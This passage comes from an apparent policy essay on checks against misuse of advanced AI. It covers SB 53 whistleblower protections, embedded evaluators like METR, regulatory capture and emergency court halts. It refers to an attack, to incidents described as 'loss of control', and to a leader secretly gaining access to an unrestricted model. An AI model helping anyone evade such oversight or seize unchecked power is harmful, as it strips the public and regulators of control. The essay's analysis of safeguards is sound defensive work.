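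None of this is law yet. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain. Regulators can also be slow to use existing laws. California sued OpenAI in November, about four months after the Hugging Face attack. The state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit may change how a company behaves, but it is too slow to interrupt an attack that lasts a few days.

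### Whistleblowers

An employee who sees a harmful order doesn't need to be given access to the information. Tips also exposed far more of the frauds in ACFE's survey than outside audits did. But the company hires, pays and can dismiss the employee, so a whistleblower depends on legal protection more than anyone else in the table.

SB 53, California's AI transparency law, also prohibits retaliation against certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue.

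Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. This exception can stop a dishonest chief executive from seeing accusations against them, but only if whoever runs the channel is willing to withhold the report.

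SB 53's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a log administrator might not qualify. It probably doesn't cover METR's evaluators either, because they aren't employees of the developers they examine. Other California law protects employees more generally when they report suspected crimes and violations, but an authorized change may not break any law. SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk as involving mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage from particular kinds of AI incident. An employee who saw a leader quietly gain private access to an unrestricted model would have to judge whether that posed such a risk.

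Even modest legal protection for employees could make a large difference when several of them know about an order. If five employees each have a 20% chance of reporting it, independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. If protection raised each person's chance to 30%, the chance of at least one report would rise to 83%. But Forethought warns that AI systems could develop weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle, in which case protecting employees wouldn't help.

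### Moving power into other hands

Forethought argues that safeguards are worth building even if a leader can remove them, and this applies to embedded evaluators. A chief executive can end METR's access, but doing so a month before a major project would warn the board and the public. The argument is weaker if the leader needs only a few weeks to cause harm, since everyone else may still be discussing the warning by then.

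Skeptics also worry that companies will influence the people who check them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has argued that private auditors such as METR have conflicts of interest. Regulators can have them too. In 2007 Countrywide, then the largest mortgage lender in the United States, changed its legal form and moved to a regulator that had a reputation for leniency and depended on fees from the firms it supervised. Congress abolished that regulator after the financial crisis. Companies can also shape rules before anyone signs them. A May 2026 draft of Trump's executive order on AI gave the government 90 days to review advanced models before release, but he delayed signing it after the industry objected, and the final order allowed 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

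Outsiders can also be a security risk. Six evaluators with access like an employee's are six more people whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe or deceive. Limiting their powers reduces the risk, as it does with outside keyholders. If the evaluators can read records and test models but can't copy the weights or change any safeguard, a corrupt one could fail to report something but couldn't easily steal the model.

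The hardest objection is that a regulator able to halt any AI company could use that threat to extract political favors. Wiblin understands why Anthropic, which has clashed with the Trump administration, wouldn't want to give federal officials wide discretion. He thinks the most dangerous arrangement would be for the same people to control AI companies, the armed forces and the intelligence services. Forethought has a similar fear, and wants several independent parties to have access to powerful systems so they can check one another.

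Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general, as well as the commerce secretary, ask the Washington court for an order. A president could then no longer protect a reckless company by telling one official to do nothing. But the change would also let more people seek an unjustified halt. If ten officials each had an independent 5% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one such request would be 40%. A court could limit the damage by letting an emergency halt take effect at once but expire within days unless a judge confirmed it.
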